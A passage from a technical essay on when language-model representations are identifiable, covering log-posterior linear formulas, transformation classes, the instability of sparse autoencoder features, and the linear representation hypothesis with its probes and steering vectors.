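where λₖ(x) is the posterior log-odds of concept k and aₖ is a fixed vector. This has twenty columns instead of a million. If the twenty vectors are linearly independent, the context vector determines all twenty log-odds.

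Texts often violate this independence, though. Someone who writes "Great, another delay" is either sincere and pleased or sarcastic and annoyed, so a reader who learns that the comment is sarcastic also learns that the writer is annoyed. Separate posteriors for sarcasm and sentiment omit this link, which the joint posterior contains.

Liu and colleagues obtain independence by considering texts that almost determine the value of every concept. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint posterior and the product of the separate posteriors then goes to zero. But this divergence gives little weight to improbable combinations of values, while the formula uses the logarithm of every combination's probability. For example, two concepts might both be 1 with probability 0.98 and both be 0 with probability 0.02, with almost no probability on the mixed cases. The product gives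 the case where both are 0 a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which is fifty times too small. If the 0.02 shrinks to 0.002, the divergence falls, but the product is five hundred times too small, so the error in the logarithm grows.

*Concept Component Analysis* states its theorem in terms of the separate posteriors from the start, so A has one column for each value of each concept, or forty columns for twenty yes-or-no concepts. In this paper, Liu and colleagues assume that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about any concept, the condition under which the flattening in the example is strongest. They still call separating the concepts again ill-posed, and add a preference for sparse solutions.

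### From the theorem to directions and probes

Liu and colleagues derive two corollaries from the simpler form. If two texts differ only in concept k, every other term cancels, and their context vectors differ by aₖ times the change in λₖ. Changing "man" to "woman" and "king" to "queen" should therefore move the vectors in parallel. Adding a multiple of aₖ to a context vector should change the posterior of that one concept. Liu and colleagues use this to explain steering, the practice of altering a model's output by adding a vector to its internal state.

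A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a concept's value from the vectors. According to the second corollary, a yes-or-no concept should have a probe whose weights have an inner product of about 1 with the concept's direction.

Without the log-posterior formula, parallel steps need another explanation. When a text determines every concept, its next-token log-odds are those of the source for that setting. Changing the gender then moves the representation by the same step for royalty and for commoners only if it shifts the log-odds between tokens by the same amount in both cases. The theorem's conditions do not include this requirement, which concerns how the source combines concepts.

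### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues began with artificial data, for which they knew the concepts. They drew random causal graphs over yes-or-no concepts and used a scrambled code to convert each combination of concept values into a series of binary observations. They then hid one observation and trained a small network to predict it from the others. To test whether the network's features captured the concepts, they used a logistic-regression probe to predict the concepts from those features. With three concepts, the probe's accuracy rose as the network received more observations. With four to eight concepts, accuracy remained high for both sparse and dense graphs.

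These results show that concepts become linearly readable when the data are informative, but they don't test the logarithmic form. A probe only has to separate the two values of a concept with a boundary. In the 0.9 and 0.1 source, a cut-off at zero on the token log-odds picks the more likely value at every posterior, even where the remainder is 3.34. The paper's later check on Pythia models has the same limitation, because it uses high probe accuracy on unseen words as evidence that the remainder is negligible. The simulations allowed a sharper test, because the exact posterior could be computed from the known source and plotted against the vectors.

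Nobody knows the full set of concepts in a trained language model, so Liu and colleagues tested the second corollary on 27 contrasts from Park and colleagues, such as verb to past tense, male to female and English to French. Each contrast had between 4 and 228 word pairs. For each one, they computed a concept direction from the differences between paired words, trained a linear probe to tell the two sides apart, and scaled the direction and the probe's weight vector to length 1. They then took the inner product of every direction with every probe. In Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the 27 × 27 table of results looked roughly like an identity matrix, with values near 1 on the diagonal and much smaller ones elsewhere.

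The diagonal pattern persisted when the paper used half of the word pairs for the directions and the other half for the probes, so the alignment isn't an artefact of using the same words twice. The pattern was also clearer than in a baseline with shuffled labels. But the alignment is weak evidence for the theorem, because simpler facts also predict it. If two clouds of points have the same even spread in every direction, the best linear classifier points along the line between their averages, whatever produced the clouds. The paper predicts only that off-diagonal values are below 1, which is true for any two unit vectors with different directions.

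An exact identity matrix would be evidence against consistent directions. The contrasts include base verb to third person ("add" to "adds"), base verb to past ("add" to "added") and third person to past ("adds" to "added"). If each is a fixed step, the third equals the second minus the first. A probe that responds to the third step must then also respond to at least one of the other two, so some off-diagonal entries can't be zero. Liu and colleagues also built eight new contrasts, including positive against negative and true against false, and found the same overall pattern, though they caution that such pairs are noisy and often differ in more than one respect.

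They also tried to check the theorem's conditions. They combined the outputs of the 27 probes into a single distribution over the 27 contrasts and used it in place of the posterior. The distances between contrasts, their proxy for TV, ran up to 0.29, and the product of TV and |log ε| stayed below 0.09, so they concluded that the remainder is negligible. But the theorem needs ε to be close to zero, and they estimated it at 0.7473. The product is small because ε is large, since |log 0.7473| is only 0.29. With ε = 0.001, the same distances would give products of up to 2. The distribution is also a doubtful substitute for a posterior over settings because it treats the 27 contrasts as mutually exclusive, when a word can be both French and plural.

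In a last set of experiments, Liu and colleagues used the theorem to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If context vectors mix log-posteriors linearly, a good feature should track the posterior of one concept. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the final layer of three Pythia models, each with 32,768 features, and matched every contrast to its most correlated feature, using a probe's output in place of the posterior. All the average correlations were below 0.8. In the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, they ranged from 0.704 to 0.771. The paper's own design, which adds a term for dependence among concepts, scored highest, but its lead over the runner-up (0.771 against 0.762) was smaller than its variation between training runs.

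Single contrasts varied far more, from 0.24 for country and capital in the smallest model to 0.995 for pronouns and possessives in the largest. The pronoun contrast has only four word pairs, so with 32,768 features to choose from, a close match could arise by chance. The evaluation also presupposes the theorem. A low correlation might mean that the autoencoder missed the concept, that the probe estimates the posterior badly, or that the vectors don't have the assumed form, and the experiment can't distinguish these.

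### Other routes to recovery

Some results, such as those in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* by Rajendran and colleagues, recover the hidden variables themselves, whereas Liu and colleagues recover only a posterior over them. As Liu and colleagues point out, Rajendran and colleagues treat both the concepts and the text as continuous and assume an invertible map between them. Invertibility means that an observation determines its hidden variables, so the posterior has no uncertainty. These assumptions are unrealistic for text, which is discrete and often compatible with several intentions or tones.

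In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) study classifiers trained on labelled data with the same loss function as language models. They prove that such a classifier recovers continuous hidden variables up to a linear transformation if the variables cluster around a centre for each class in a specified way. Next-token prediction is also classification, with tokens as the classes, but the theorem would apply to it only if the hidden variables behind text clustered by next token in that way.

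The closest comparison for uncertain concepts is *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai and colleagues (2024). They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at each step and influences the visible symbol. Because they had designed the source, they could compute the exact posterior over hidden states after every sequence. They found that a linear map could recover the posterior itself, rather than its logarithm, from the network's vectors.

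This need not contradict the softmax formula. The probability of each token, Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), is always linear in the posterior, so a network that represents the posterior can easily compute its predictions and take logarithms at the end. With only a few symbols, the effective subspace is small, and a wider network can store the posterior outside it. When tokens are weakly informative, even the log-odds are linear in the posterior, as the last column of the table shows.

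Tokens in natural text differ in how much they reveal about a concept such as the text's language, which "Bonjour" nearly determines and a comma barely narrows down. The log-odds between two tokens that each nearly determine a concept follow the logarithm of the concept's posterior. For two weakly informative tokens, the log-odds follow the posterior itself, and most pairs presumably fall in between. Neither linear formula alone is therefore likely to describe the whole context vector of a model that predicts natural text well.

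## What each class of transformations leaves undetermined

Most of the results so far hold "up to a linear transformation", so an interpreter can use them to make claims only about properties of the vectors that stay the same under every such transformation. The predictions don't determine the other properties.

Suppose a representation of four nouns has two coordinates, gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and number (1 for plural, −1 for singular). The last three columns show other quantities computed from these two.

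| Noun | Gender | Number | Gender + number | Gender − number | Gender × number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| actor | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| actress | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| actors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| actresses | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The next table ranks the usual classes of transformations from the weakest guarantee to the strongest. An affine map is a linear map followed by a constant shift. If the diversity condition holds, predictions determine token vectors up to an affine map and context vectors up to a linear map.

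| Allowed transformations | What survives | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | Information | Linear separability, parallelism, distances, axes |
| Invertible affine maps | Information, linear separability, parallelism | The origin, distances, angles, axes |
| Invertible linear maps | The same, and the origin | Distances, angles, axes |
| Rotations and reflections | The same, and distances and angles | Axes |
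| Reordering and rescaling of coordinates | Everything that linear maps preserve, and individual axes | Distances, angles, and the order, sign, units and names of the axes |

Each class in the table, from invertible maps to rotations, is a subset of the one before it. The last class, reordering and rescaling coordinates, is a subset of the linear maps but not of the rotations, because stretching one coordinate more than another changes angles. It comes last because it is the only class that preserves individual axes, which claims about single concepts usually require.

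### Invertible maps and "grue"

An invertible map never merges two different vectors, but this guarantees only that a sufficiently flexible decoder could work out from the transformed vectors whatever a decoder could work out from the originals.

Suppose we replace number with the product in the last column of the first table, and call it "gumber". Gumber equals gender for plural nouns and is the opposite of gender for singular ones. Gender and gumber carry the same information as gender and number, because multiplying gender by gumber gives number. But a linear probe can no longer recover number from the new pair, because the plural nouns are at two opposite corners of a square and the singular nouns are at the other two.

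Nelson Goodman used a predicate of this form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that time and found green is also grue, so the same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for the remaining emeralds. The definition of grue mentions a time, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a time to define green. Gumber likewise looks contrived only to someone who starts with number, because someone who starts with gumber would define number as whether gender and gumber match.

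Goodman's answer appealed to the history of a language, in which people have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue". Theorists of representation learning look for a mathematical condition instead, and an obvious candidate is that the latent concepts vary independently. If the four nouns are equally common, gender and number are independent, but so are gender and gumber, so this condition does not rule out gumber.

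The same happens with continuous variables. Suppose two latents are independent Gaussians with equal variance, and we rotate each point around the centre of their distribution by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Points on a circle stay on that circle and remain evenly spread, so the distribution is unchanged and the new coordinates are also independent Gaussians. Yet each new coordinate is a nonlinear mixture of the old ones. If one process generates images from the original latents, another can generate the same images from the new latents by first undoing the rotation. The argument also covers other independent continuous variables, because stretching each coordinate separately makes them Gaussian.

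Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999) that we can construct independent coordinates from any data. With two measurements, we can replace the first by its percentile and the second by its percentile among cases with the same first measurement. The second percentile has the same uniform distribution for every value of the first, so the two are independent even if the data contain no independent causes. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that independence alone cannot identify the underlying causes. They also trained more than 12,000 models on images and found that the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

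Softmax rules out such transformations between two language models with the same predictions, but it rules them out between a model and the source of the text only if we assume that the source has a similar form.

### Linear maps and the trouble with cosine similarity

An invertible linear map can replace gender and number with their sum and difference. A linear probe can still recover gender by averaging the two new coordinates. The step from "actor" to "actress" is still the same as the step from "actors" to "actresses", since both are now (−2, −2). Gumber, the grue-like coordinate, still has no linear probe, because the four combinations of gender and number lie at the corners of a parallelogram, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The linear class therefore excludes gumber, but it leaves undetermined whether the axes are gender and number or their sum and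 difference.

Linear maps can also change angles. In the earlier pair of models, the context vectors were 90° apart in one and 135° apart in the other. This affects cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by their lengths, which researchers often use to judge how closely two concepts are related. If we replace gender with the sum and keep number, the cosine between the step from female to male and the step from singular to plural rises from 0 to 0.71. A suitable linear map can give two vectors any angle strictly between 0° and 180°, unless they lie along the same line.

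Park and colleagues proposed a remedy in their paper on the linear representation hypothesis. They compute the covariance matrix Σ of the token vectors, counting each token in the vocabulary once, and define the causal inner product of two token differences u and v as uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix B changes Σ to BΣBᵀ, and the two changes cancel. In the earlier model with the tokens "king", "queen" and "cabbage", the cosine between king minus queen and king minus cabbage was 0.45 with one set of vectors and 0 with another that made the same predictions. The causal inner product gives 0.5 for both sets. (The value itself is uninteresting, since three tokens in a plane always end up equally far apart.)

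For context vectors, the corresponding inner product, f(x)ᵀΣf(x′), is the covariance across the vocabulary between the model's log-probabilities after x and after x′. The angles therefore no longer depend on arbitrary coordinates, though they still depend on the choice to weight every token equally. Weighting tokens by frequency would give a different inner product and different angles, also determined only by the predictions.

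Park and colleagues justify their choice by requiring concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as gender and language, to be perpendicular. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leaves one positive factor per concept undetermined, which they set to 1. Because these concepts are perpendicular by assumption, the angles between them aren't independent evidence that the concepts are separate.

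If two models use the same inner product and make the same predictions, they can differ only by a rotation or reflection. This still doesn't identify the gender axis, because the sum and difference of the gender axis and the other axis are also perpendicular, and rotating the square of four nouns by 45° swaps the original pair of axes for this one.

### Assumptions that fix the axes

Recovering single axes requires stronger assumptions about the source. Comon's theorem on independent components assumes independence and non-Gaussian distributions. If the four nouns are equally common, the sum and difference of gender and number are uncorrelated but not independent, because the difference must be 0 whenever the sum is 2. Independence therefore identifies gender and number among their linear mixtures, though it couldn't if both were Gaussian with equal variance.

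Data from several environments can help identify the concepts even in the Gaussian case. The covariance between the sum and difference of gender and number equals the variance of gender minus the variance of number. Suppose a second corpus has equal numbers of male and female nouns, but 90% of its nouns are plural and the two concepts are still independent. The variance of number falls from 1 to 0.36, so the sum and difference now have a covariance of 0.64, while gender and number are uncorrelated in both corpora.

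Interventions identify the axes more directly. An edit that changes only the number of each noun moves one coordinate of the original pair, but it moves both the sum and the difference. If we know that each edit changed a single concept, the edits reveal the axes, even if we don't know which concept each one changed. Ordinary training text rarely comes with this information.

Sparsity, the assumption that few latents are nonzero at once, is the most common choice for language models, but it can favour the wrong axes. Each of the four nouns has both a gender and a number, so it has two nonzero coordinates on those axes but only one on the axes for their sum and difference. A method that selects the sparsest description would therefore report an axis from "actress" to "actors" and another from "actresses" to "actor", instead of gender and number.

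### Two routes from mixtures to single latents

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when such assumptions are enough for a network trained to classify labelled data. It assumes that an invertible function maps n continuous latents z to the input, and that the true label probabilities are softmax(Wz) for some matrix W. Let n′ be the rank of W after centring its rows, which corresponds to the effective complexity of the source, and let m be the number of coordinates in the network's last layer.

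If m is at least n′, the best possible network computes Az + ν(z), where A is a matrix of rank n′ and ν(z) has no effect on the predictions. If n′ is smaller than n, A loses some of the latents. The proof compares log-odds, as in the theorem for two models, with the source in place of the second model.

Zhou and Klindt prove that if m is smaller than n′, the best network is generically nonlinear in the latents. In their experiments on artificial sources with eight effective dimensions and 64 classes, a nonlinear network matched the true probabilities better than a linear one when both had fewer than eight coordinates, and both were nearly perfect with eight or more. The effective complexity of human text probably exceeds the width of any model, so the case where m is smaller than n′ would be the relevant one if their account of the source carried over to text. They describe the result as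 a failure of identifiability, but it concerns only structural identifiability, meaning recovery of the latents.

One theorem on identifying single axes assumes that the latents are non-negative and follow independent exponential distributions within each class. The network has exactly as many output coordinates as there are latents, its outputs can't be negative, and their total variance within classes is fixed. Under these conditions, the optimal network with the smallest average squared output recovers the latents up to order and positive rescaling.

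For example, if z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated latents with mean 1 and variance 1, a coordinate that computes z₁ − z₂ would sometimes be negative, so the first restriction excludes it. A coordinate az₁ + bz₂ has variance a² + b² and mean square 2a² + 2b² + 2ab. With the variance held at 1, the mean square is 2 for a coordinate containing only one latent and 3 for an equal mixture, so minimising the squared output removes the mixture.

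In simulations that met the assumptions, with a mild penalty on large weights, the average correlation between latents and their matched coordinates was 0.994. Without the penalty, it was 0.829 after a million updates. The correlation fell to 0.770 when Zhou and Klindt flipped the sign of each latent with probability 0.1, and to 0.049 when they did so with probability 0.5. Concepts in language often have two opposite values, such as positive and negative sentiment, so non-negative latents may not describe them.

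The other route allows more latents than dimensions. If at most k latents are nonzero at once, and A maps no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero, then two different settings of the latents never produce the same output. For example, if three latents contribute along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one can be active, the output (2, 2) must come from the third. If two can be active, it could also come from the first and second together.

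Zhou and Klindt present this as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders work. But solving for the latents this way requires knowing A, which an autoencoder has to learn from the outputs alone. In their experiment, which compressed 16 latents to eight dimensions, recovery was nearly perfect when the method used the known A. When it also had to learn the directions, the average correlation was about 0.86 with one active latent and declined as more became active. The network was also linear by construction, so the experiment doesn't test whether an ordinary network would become linear.

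### Unmixing log-posteriors

*Concept Component Analysis* applies sparsity to the log-posterior formula. Liu and colleagues train a linear encoder to turn each context vector into a list of features, and a linear decoder to rebuild the vector from them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder penalises the features directly, because a feature of zero means something is absent. In the log-posterior formula, zero means a probability of 1, so Liu and colleagues penalise the exponentials of the features instead. In practice they use smoother functions, since exact exponentials can make training unstable.

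This penalty probably does not fix the axes. Liu and colleagues mostly use the sum of absolute values, and the true posteriors of each concept add up to 1, so their penalty is the same whether they are sharp or flat. With exact exponentials, training could also subtract a constant t from every feature and adjust the decoder's bias to compensate. This would leave the reconstruction unchanged and multiply the penalty by e⁻ᵗ, which a large enough t makes as small as we like. Normalising the features prevents this, as long as the normalisation has no learned offset. Liu and colleagues normalise the features in most variants, but they do so to reduce overfitting.

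Liu and colleagues compared their features with probe outputs on the 27 contrasts used in their earlier work. The best variant reached average correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.80 across five models, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. But on the smallest Pythia model, the correlation hardly depended on the strength of the penalty, so sparsity may contribute little to the improvement. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, their features often did better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They acknowledge that several sparse solutions can fit the same vectors equally well, and that some may capture noise.

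### Different seeds, different features

If sparsity fixed the axes in practice, sparse autoencoders trained on the same vectors should learn the same features, apart from their order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They found the best one-to-one pairing between the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors and the two decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is less of a problem here because both autoencoders were trained on the same network's vectors. On Pythia 160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features. On Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

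Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss, and conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the space. The experiment shows that a researcher who trains one autoencoder can't assume its features are the ones the theory would identify. If Paulo and Belrose are right about the cause, though, the best solution could still be unique.

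The amount of disagreement depends on the type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest features for each vector, on a middle layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. With an older type that penalises the sum of the features, 76% to 81% of features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors less accurately. About 8% of the TopK version's features were still unstable after training on up to ten billion tokens.

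Together, the unstable features spanned similar subspaces in different runs, so they weren't simply noise. To find out how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time because different runs learned different axes for the plane, much as the same plane can be described by gender and number or by their sum and difference. In GPT-2 the subspace of unstable features is far larger, with an effective dimension around 60% of the full space, so this explanation may cover only part of the instability there.

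Reproducibility also takes more data than good reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. The proportion of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller amounts. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that features converge as data increase, but only by assuming that the best solutions all contain the same features, which is disputed.

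Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that easily computed statistics from a single run can predict which TopK features will recur in other runs. The best predictor is how many other features point in similar directions, and features with more of these neighbours are more stable. The matching rule could explain part of this effect, since a feature in a crowded region has more chances to be matched with a close neighbour in another run.

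Seeds could agree perfectly on a feature that is incorrect. In the example of the four nouns, every seed might find the sum and difference if sparsity favours them. The features also depend on the network's coordinates. Autoencoders minimise squared distance, which rotations preserve but other linear maps generally don't, so an autoencoder could find different features in two language models that make identical predictions.

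### Which claims each class supports

If a theorem identifies the vectors only up to an invertible map, an interpreter can say that they contain the information needed to tell singular from plural, but not how they encode it. If the map must be linear or affine, the interpreter can also say that a linear rule separates singular from plural, or that changing the gender moves the vector by the same step in the singular and the plural. To call two concepts similar because the angle between their directions is small, the interpreter needs a justified inner product, which narrows the class to rotations. Only recovery up to reordering and rescaling supports the claim that a coordinate varies with exactly one latent.

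Even then, the theorem doesn't determine which concept the latent represents. Suppose a coordinate is positive for "actors" and negative for "actor". The sign is a convention, and the coordinate might track how many things a noun refers to or which verb form it takes. The two properties differ for "scissors", which takes a plural verb but can refer to one object, so an interpreter who thinks of that word can test the two labels. Other labels will agree on every word anyone has tried but disagree on untested words, as "green" and "grue" do for objects. If two concepts play interchangeable roles in text, more text wouldn't help an interpreter choose between them.

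## What it means for a concept to be a direction

Under every invertible linear map, some linear rule still separates the four nouns into singular and plural, and changing the gender still moves the vector by the same step for singular and plural nouns. Claims like these fall under the "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. Park and colleagues distinguish three versions. In the first, differences are parallel, so queen minus king points the same way as woman minus man. In the second, a linear probe can recover the probability of a concept's value from the context vector. In the third, adding a suitable vector to the context vector changes one concept, such as the language from English to French, and leaves other concepts as they were.

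### Parallel differences, readability and control

A concept can have parallel differences without being readable, and vice versa. Suppose a model stores four words along a line, with man at 0, woman at 1, king at 2 and queen at 3. Every step from male to female is +1, but no cut-off separates the female words from the male ones. If the model instead stores man at (0, 0), woman at (1, 0), king at (0, 3) and queen at (1, 5), the first coordinate gives the gender, but the steps from male to female are (1, 0) and (1, 2), which aren't parallel.

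Some properties are readable and useless for control. A probe could read the number of commas from a coordinate that has no effect on the predictions, and adding to that coordinate would change nothing. More often, adding a probe's weights to the context vector changes too much. Take these token vectors:

| king | queen | King | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The step from male to female is always (1, 0), and the log-odds of a female word over a male one equal the first coordinate of the context vector, so a gender probe has the weights (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of queen over king by 1. It also raises the log-odds of King over king by 1, because the step from lower case to upper case, (1, 1), has an inner product of 1 with the added vector. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of queen over king by the same amount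 without affecting capitalization. All three versions hold for gender in this model, but the vector used to measure gender, (1, 0), differs from the one used to change gender alone, (1, −1).

Park and colleagues prove general versions of these links. If the token vectors in every male–female pair differ by a positive multiple of one vector v, the log-odds within each pair are a positive multiple of f(x)·v, so v can serve as the weights of a probe. Control requires a vector that has a positive inner product with v and a zero inner product with the corresponding vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Their causal inner product converts v into such a vector. In the example, multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse covariance matrix of the four token vectors gives (4, −4), which has the same direction as (1, −1).

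They tested all three versions on the final layer of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the male–female direction did not. After "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the converted gender vector made "queen" the most probable next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

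A probe trained on labelled text may also rely on correlated concepts. If French texts are disproportionately about men, for example, it may use maleness as evidence of French, whereas a direction computed from word pairs would not. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, show how to steer with a probe while disturbing other concepts as little as possible. They add the probe's weights to the average of the token vectors, weighted by predicted probability, and then find the context vector that produces the new average. In the king and queen example, the average is p(1, 0) + q(1, 1), where p is the probability of a female word and q is the probability of a capitalised one. Adding a multiple of (1, 0) changes p and leaves q alone. On Gemma-3-4B, they steered a sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" towards third-person verbs. Their method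 moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", whereas adding the weights directly to the context vector also made the unrelated word "to" more likely partway through.

The two kinds of vector also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Doubling every context vector doubles the step between two texts, but a probe then needs weights half as large to give the same readings. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove that a rule for turning probes into steps is consistent with every invertible linear change of coordinates only if it always returns zero. Any other rule needs an inner product. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another. Their main example is a study of how chat models refuse requests, in which Arditi and colleagues used one array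 of numbers in two ways. They added it to the model's vectors, where its length matters, and removed the component along it, where only the line it lies on matters. Both interventions worked, and they reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction.

Word pairs also cover only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of single words expresses truthfulness, and that one pair can illustrate several concepts. Lee and colleagues give the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extend their account to such cases. They represent "is an animal" by a vector of its own and a concept with several values by a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

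### Proportional log-odds

For differences between token vectors, Marconato and colleagues state exactly what parallelism means for the predictions. Their Lemma 8 concerns any two pairs of tokens, such as easy/easiest and lucky/luckiest. The two differences are parallel in the effective subspace if and only if there is a nonzero constant β such that

log [p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x)] = β log [p(luckiest | x) / p(lucky | x)] for every text x.

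The probabilities in this table are invented, with β = 2.

| Text so far | lucky | luckiest | Log-odds of luckiest | easy | easiest | Log-odds of easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of all the guesses, this was the" | 0.010 | 0.030 | 1.10 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 2.20 |
| "She has always been very" | 0.040 | 0.010 | −1.39 | 0.016 | 0.001 | −2.77 |
| "He called it the" | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |

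The log-odds of easiest over easy are the inner product of f(x) with u = g(easiest) − g(easy), and those of luckiest over lucky are its inner product with v = g(luckiest) − g(lucky). If u equals βv in the effective subspace, the first log-odds are β times the second after every text. Conversely, if the first are β times the second after every text, then u − βv is perpendicular to every context vector, so it has no component in the effective subspace and u equals βv there.

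The condition is demanding because it must hold for every text. After "Take it", the idiom "take it easy" makes "easy" far more probable than "easiest". If the log-odds of "easiest" fall to −9 there, the log-odds of "luckiest" must fall to −4.5, even though the idiom has nothing to do with luck. Exact parallelism is therefore unlikely for real words. This fits the LLaMA-2 results, where the paired differences were roughly aligned but not exactly parallel.

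### Asking a model about a text

Lemma 8 covers single tokens, but researchers also want to know whether a context vector encodes a property of a whole text, such as its language. Marconato and colleagues define this by appending a question to the text and looking at the model's answer, so their definition doesn't need latent concepts.

Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and q the query "Is the text written in English?". The model computes one vector, f(s), before the query and another, f(s q), after it. Choose a subspace Γ that contains the token differences relevant to the answer, here the line along g(yes) − g(no), and let P project vectors onto it. The model represents the query linearly on Γ if there are a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector a such that

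P f(s q) = P (A f(s) + a) for every text s.

Marconato and colleagues call this relational linearity, adapting an idea from Paccanaro and Hinton (2001). It implies that a linear probe on f(s) can predict the answer before anyone asks the question. For example, let g(yes) − g(no) be (0, 2), let A have the rows (1, 0) and (1, −1), and let a be (0, 0.5). If f(s) is (3, 1), then A f(s) + a is (3, 2.5), so the log-odds of yes over no are 5. A probe with weights (2, −2) and constant 1 gives the same result directly from f(s), since 6 − 2 + 1 = 5.

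The probe predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model always mistook Dutch for English, relational linearity would give us a probe for "English or Dutch".

The definition again covers every text, which is a demanding requirement for a final-layer vector. When the next token doesn't depend on the language, the vector may hardly reflect it, as with the two prompts that began with "OK". A probe that relied on such tiny differences would need very large weights.

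### Properties shared by all models with the same predictions

Because the relevant parts of two such models are linearly related, a linear formula in one translates into a linear formula in the other. In the simplest case, with equal widths and the diversity condition, f(s) = M f′(s) for an invertible matrix M. Substituting this into f(s q) = A f(s) + a gives

f′(s q) = M⁻¹A M f′(s) + M⁻¹a.

The second model therefore also represents the query linearly, with a different matrix and a different vector.

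Marconato and colleagues prove the general version as Theorem 14. Suppose one model represents a query linearly on Γ, Γ lies within the effective subspace for tokens, and the part of f(s) that the formula uses lies within the effective subspace for contexts. Then every model with the same next-token distribution represents the query linearly on the corresponding subspace. The diversity condition guarantees both subspace conditions. When they are met, relational linearity and the linear probing that follows from it each hold in all of these models or in none.

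Without the condition on f(s), the probe could rely on a coordinate outside the effective subspace, and it would fail in an equivalent model that scrambles that coordinate.

The condition also has a simple reading in terms of probabilities. A linear formula confined to the effective subspace for contexts can use only the log-odds of next tokens. For the English query, relational linearity therefore means that there are a constant b and weights wᵢ such that

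log [p(yes | s q) / p(no | s q)] = b + Σ wᵢ log [p(yᵢ | s) / p(y0 | s)] for every text s.

So the answer to the question must be a fixed weighted sum of how strongly the model predicted various words, perhaps "the" or "et", just before the question. The equation contains no vectors, so if it holds for one model, it holds for every model with the same distribution.

Theorem 15 shows that two vectors in the span of the token differences are parallel in one model's effective subspace if and only if the corresponding vectors are parallel in the other's. The full vectors may be parallel in one model but not in the other. For example, if the third coordinate of every context vector is zero, two models could make identical predictions even though one has the token differences (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0), which are parallel, and the other has (1, 2, 5) and (2, 4, −3), which are not.

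These linear properties are therefore properties of the predicted distribution. Someone who had only the probabilities could in principle check whether two token differences are parallel in the effective subspace, or whether a probe for English exists. If we find parallel differences in one model, we can expect them in its equivalents, as far as the theorem applies. But the theorems don't explain why real distributions have such properties. They apply equally to a distribution in which easy/easiest and lucky/luckiest have unrelated log-odds, and in that case none of the equivalent models has parallel differences for these pairs.

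### The weekday circle

Days of the week don't fit a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in calendar order around a circle in a plane, and do the same for the months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and examining the vectors reconstructed from each group.

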